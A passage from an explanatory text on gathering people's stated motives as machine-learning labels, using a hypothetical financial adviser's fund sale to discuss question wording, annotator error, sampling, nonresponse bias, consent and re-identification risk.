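| Repeat in May | "Low risk" | An unstable answer | A lie or mistake that the adviser repeats |

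The adviser gave two different goals and recommended fund A less often once it stopped paying a higher commission. A developer therefore shouldn't use "steady growth" as the ground truth for the March sale. But the record also doesn't prove that the adviser wanted the commission. Fund A may have performed badly in the spring, and the adviser may have forgotten the details by May. The developer could label the goal as uncertain and keep the evidence for both explanations.

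### Asking the question well

Eckman and colleagues recommend writing questions at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13) and putting definitions in the question itself, because people rarely open links to them. They also recommend asking a few people what they think a question means before using it. This could reveal, for example, that an adviser takes "for this client" as a hint not to mention the commission.

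Examples in a question can also narrow the answers. If the question offers "growth" and "income" as possible goals, advisers may leave out less common ones. A checklist of reasons has a similar problem, because people tend to tick the first reasonable options and ignore the rest. Separate yes-or-no questions make them consider each reason, though some people say "yes" to almost anything.

The layout of a labelling task can by itself change the data. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment that tested five designs for labelling tweets. Depending on the design, annotators marked between 52% and 59% of tweets as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. A dataset should therefore include a copy of the screen that annotators saw as well as the question's wording.

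The order of questions also affects the answers. An adviser who has just answered a question about commissions may be more defensive when asked about the client's interests. Randomizing the order for each adviser prevents a single order from affecting everyone, though it doesn't remove the effect. If the dataset records the order each adviser saw, researchers can measure the difference it makes.

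A "don't know" option is easy to add. In one labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, fewer than 3% of annotators chose it, and offering it didn't change the overall distribution of labels. This suggests that people don't use it just to avoid thinking. But the option will probably reveal few non-attitudes, so an adviser who doesn't choose it may still have had no goal in mind.

The audience field should include the person asking the question. Eckman and colleagues report that an interviewer's age, gender and race can influence answers, especially about opinions. Recording how long each answer took is also useful, since an adviser who spent two seconds on the page probably didn't think back to 3 March. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because the adviser may have been thinking carefully, inventing an excuse or taking a phone call.

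### What can a repeat or a colleague add?

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by the item, the annotator and the occasion. In the adviser example, a confusing question could mislead everyone, one adviser could always give flattering answers, and another could be tired that day. Repeating the question mainly helps to detect errors caused by the occasion.

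Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Whether people rejected their own earlier work depended much more on the annotator than on the sentences. Four annotators are too few to show how much people differ in general, but the result shows why a developer should measure each person's consistency separately.

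A researcher could adapt this method by mixing the adviser's explanation of the March sale with several plausible alternatives and asking the adviser in May which ones are accurate. An adviser who didn't recognise the original would have less reason to defend it. But they might accept a false alternative, as many people did in the choice blindness experiments, or reject a true explanation because they had forgotten the sale.

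The colleague should report what they saw or heard, such as whether the adviser compared fees, before guessing at a motive. Observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments described people's priorities less accurately than the people themselves did. A colleague who knows the adviser well might do better, but one who earns the same commission might also want to protect the practice.

### Checking everyone or checking a sample

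Matching people to documents takes a lot of work. Chhabra and both coauthors worked on it extensively, and had to search professional websites and medical board records for surgeons who had changed their names or used nicknames.

Suppose the basic question costs £3 per adviser, and the rest of the record costs another £20. Complete records for 1,000 advisers would cost £23,000. If the firm asked everyone the basic question but completed the record for only a random 100, it would pay £5,000. If 20 of those 100 records cast serious doubt on the stated goal, the firm could estimate that the same is true of about 20% of all its advisers, give or take 8 percentage points. That is enough to warn users about the dataset, but not to correct each label, because the firm wouldn't know which of the other 900 answers to doubt.

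The sample also has to stay random after people decide whether to take part. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 advisers acted for the commission. If half of them and 90% of the others let the researcher link their answers to their sales, the linked records will cover 780 advisers, of whom only 150, or 19%, acted for the commission. Even if the researcher identified every motive correctly, the estimate would be 11 points too low. The researcher should at least report how many people refused and compare their original answers with those of the people who agreed.

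### Consent, withdrawal and re-identification

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note that annotators usually do a task and aren't the subject of a study, but that research on the annotators themselves clearly involves human subjects. A record of the adviser's motives is about the adviser, so the adviser's agreement to answer one question shouldn't count as agreement to everything in the table. The researcher should ask separately for permission to use the sales file, contact a colleague, repeat the question and train models on the result. The client and the colleague may also need to give permission, because the record contains information about them.

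Chawla and colleagues had participants sign a consent form that covered later use of their data, and told them they could withdraw at any time. They also removed worker IDs before publishing the dialogues. But withdrawal is much harder after publication, because a dataset's creators can't delete every copy that others have downloaded, and deleting a record doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it. Advisers should know the last date on which withdrawal will be fully effective. A developer can set a later date by letting outsiders analyse the data on a secure server rather than download it.

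Removing the adviser's name offers little protection from the employer, who has the same sales file. If only one adviser sold £20,000 of fund A on 3 March, the employer can easily find the record and read the adviser's answer. Publishing only "March" and "£10,000 to £50,000" would make this harder, but it would also make the data less useful for checking. If commissions changed on 15 March, nobody could tell whether the sale came before or after the change. The researcher could keep the exact details in a restricted file, use them for the checks, and publish only the results and the broader categories.

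Free text is harder to anonymise. An adviser who mentions a client's divorce, or a camper who describes a family trip, may be recognisable without any ID. A colleague's comment can also identify its author if only one colleague was in the room.

### When checking makes people less candid

An adviser who knows a researcher will compare their answer with a contract, a sales file and a colleague's account may be more careful not to lie. But they may also give the safest answer, refuse to take part or change how they sell funds during the study. Eckman and colleagues mention that some crowdworkers already give false demographic details to protect their privacy. Asking for more personal details to check people's answers could therefore lead more people to give false details, which would also make them harder to match to other records. Randomized response would protect the adviser better, but the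 researcher couldn't compare a disguised answer with that adviser's sales.

A researcher can measure how much a request to link advisers' records affects their candour. Half the advisers, chosen at random, receive the request before the question about commission, and the other half receive it afterwards. Any adviser can refuse the request and can also delete their answers. Suppose 10% of the first group and 18% of the second initially say that the commission influenced them. The request probably discouraged about 8% of advisers from admitting it, although a fair comparison would have to include deleted answers in the totals.

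The firm could then use the second group's initial answers to estimate how many advisers will admit to being influenced, and use the linked records to study how advisers' statements differ from their sales. Neither method would identify advisers who deny the influence in both conditions and whose sales look the same as everyone else's.
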